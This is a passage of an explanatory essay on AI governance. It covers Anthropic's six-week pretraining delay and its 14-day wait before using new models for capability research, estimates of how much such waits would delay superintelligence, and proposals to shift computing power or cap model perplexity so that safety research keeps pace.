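Abundant automated labour could still help safety research more than capability research. GovAI notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Extra researchers help most where progress is limited more by a shortage of people than of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate gives research effort and computing power equal weight, and under that assumption unlimited effort makes progress only about five times faster. If computing power had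 only a fifth of the weight in safety research, the same formula would allow a speed-up of about 42 times.

That figure is an upper limit for a hypothetical field, and some safety research needs a lot of computing because it has to use the largest models. The optimistic case also depends on AI being able to do all the thinking and on people being able to tell which results to believe. Lermen's argument is mostly about those two conditions. Companies would also have to give safety researchers enough agents and chips.

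### Slowing capability research

Companies can also help safety research keep up by slowing capability research. Anthropic used to be sceptical of slowing down alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued, Fortune (2026) reports.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay could last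 longer if safety and security haven't improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026).

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that other research continues during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

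Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. As worded, his proposal would bar companies from using a new model to improve future models' capabilities during the wait, but not from using it for safety research. Safety researchers could therefore use the best model before capability researchers do, which would directly change the order of automation.

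The wait has a limited effect because capability researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make them 10% faster, using the old one for 14 days would set them back only about 1.3 days. These delays add up over successive models, and each wait sets them back further if later models bring larger speed-ups.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It contrasts the results with the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes moving computing power away from capability research.

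| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | Intelligence explosion: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

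These estimates aren't independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model. They also measure delays to different milestones. Lifland says the effects of a 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain, and the same presumably applies to the shorter wait.

Moving computing power out of capability research could slow that research and also speed up safety research, because safety researchers could use some of it. In Larsen and Dean's example of their proposal, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research and 4% in other research, which includes safety. Afterwards the shares are 19% and 11%, and most of the rest serves customers. Capability research goes from using 16 times as much computing power as other research to using less than twice as much. A company could also move researchers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is transferring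 a significant number of them from capability work to safety.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested making the pace of capability research depend on safety research. Developers would agree on common limits for their models, based partly on how well the models predict text, and stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the proposal would be useful but worse than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could manipulate the measure of text prediction.

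Anthropic's other new restriction could have the opposite effect on the order in which AI automates fields. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause reduces the risk of misuse, but chemists and biologists may have to wait for models that Anthropic's own staff can use after 14 days.

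Amodei still rejects a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He also believes AI companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees and thinks safety research needs many more years, which would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while staying at the frontier also pushes its rivals to race.

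*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AISI, says AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that risks appear while a model is still in development. AISI is asking developers to work with it on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards. It isn't trying to make them compulsory, so for now each company would still decide how much risk to accept on the public's behalf.
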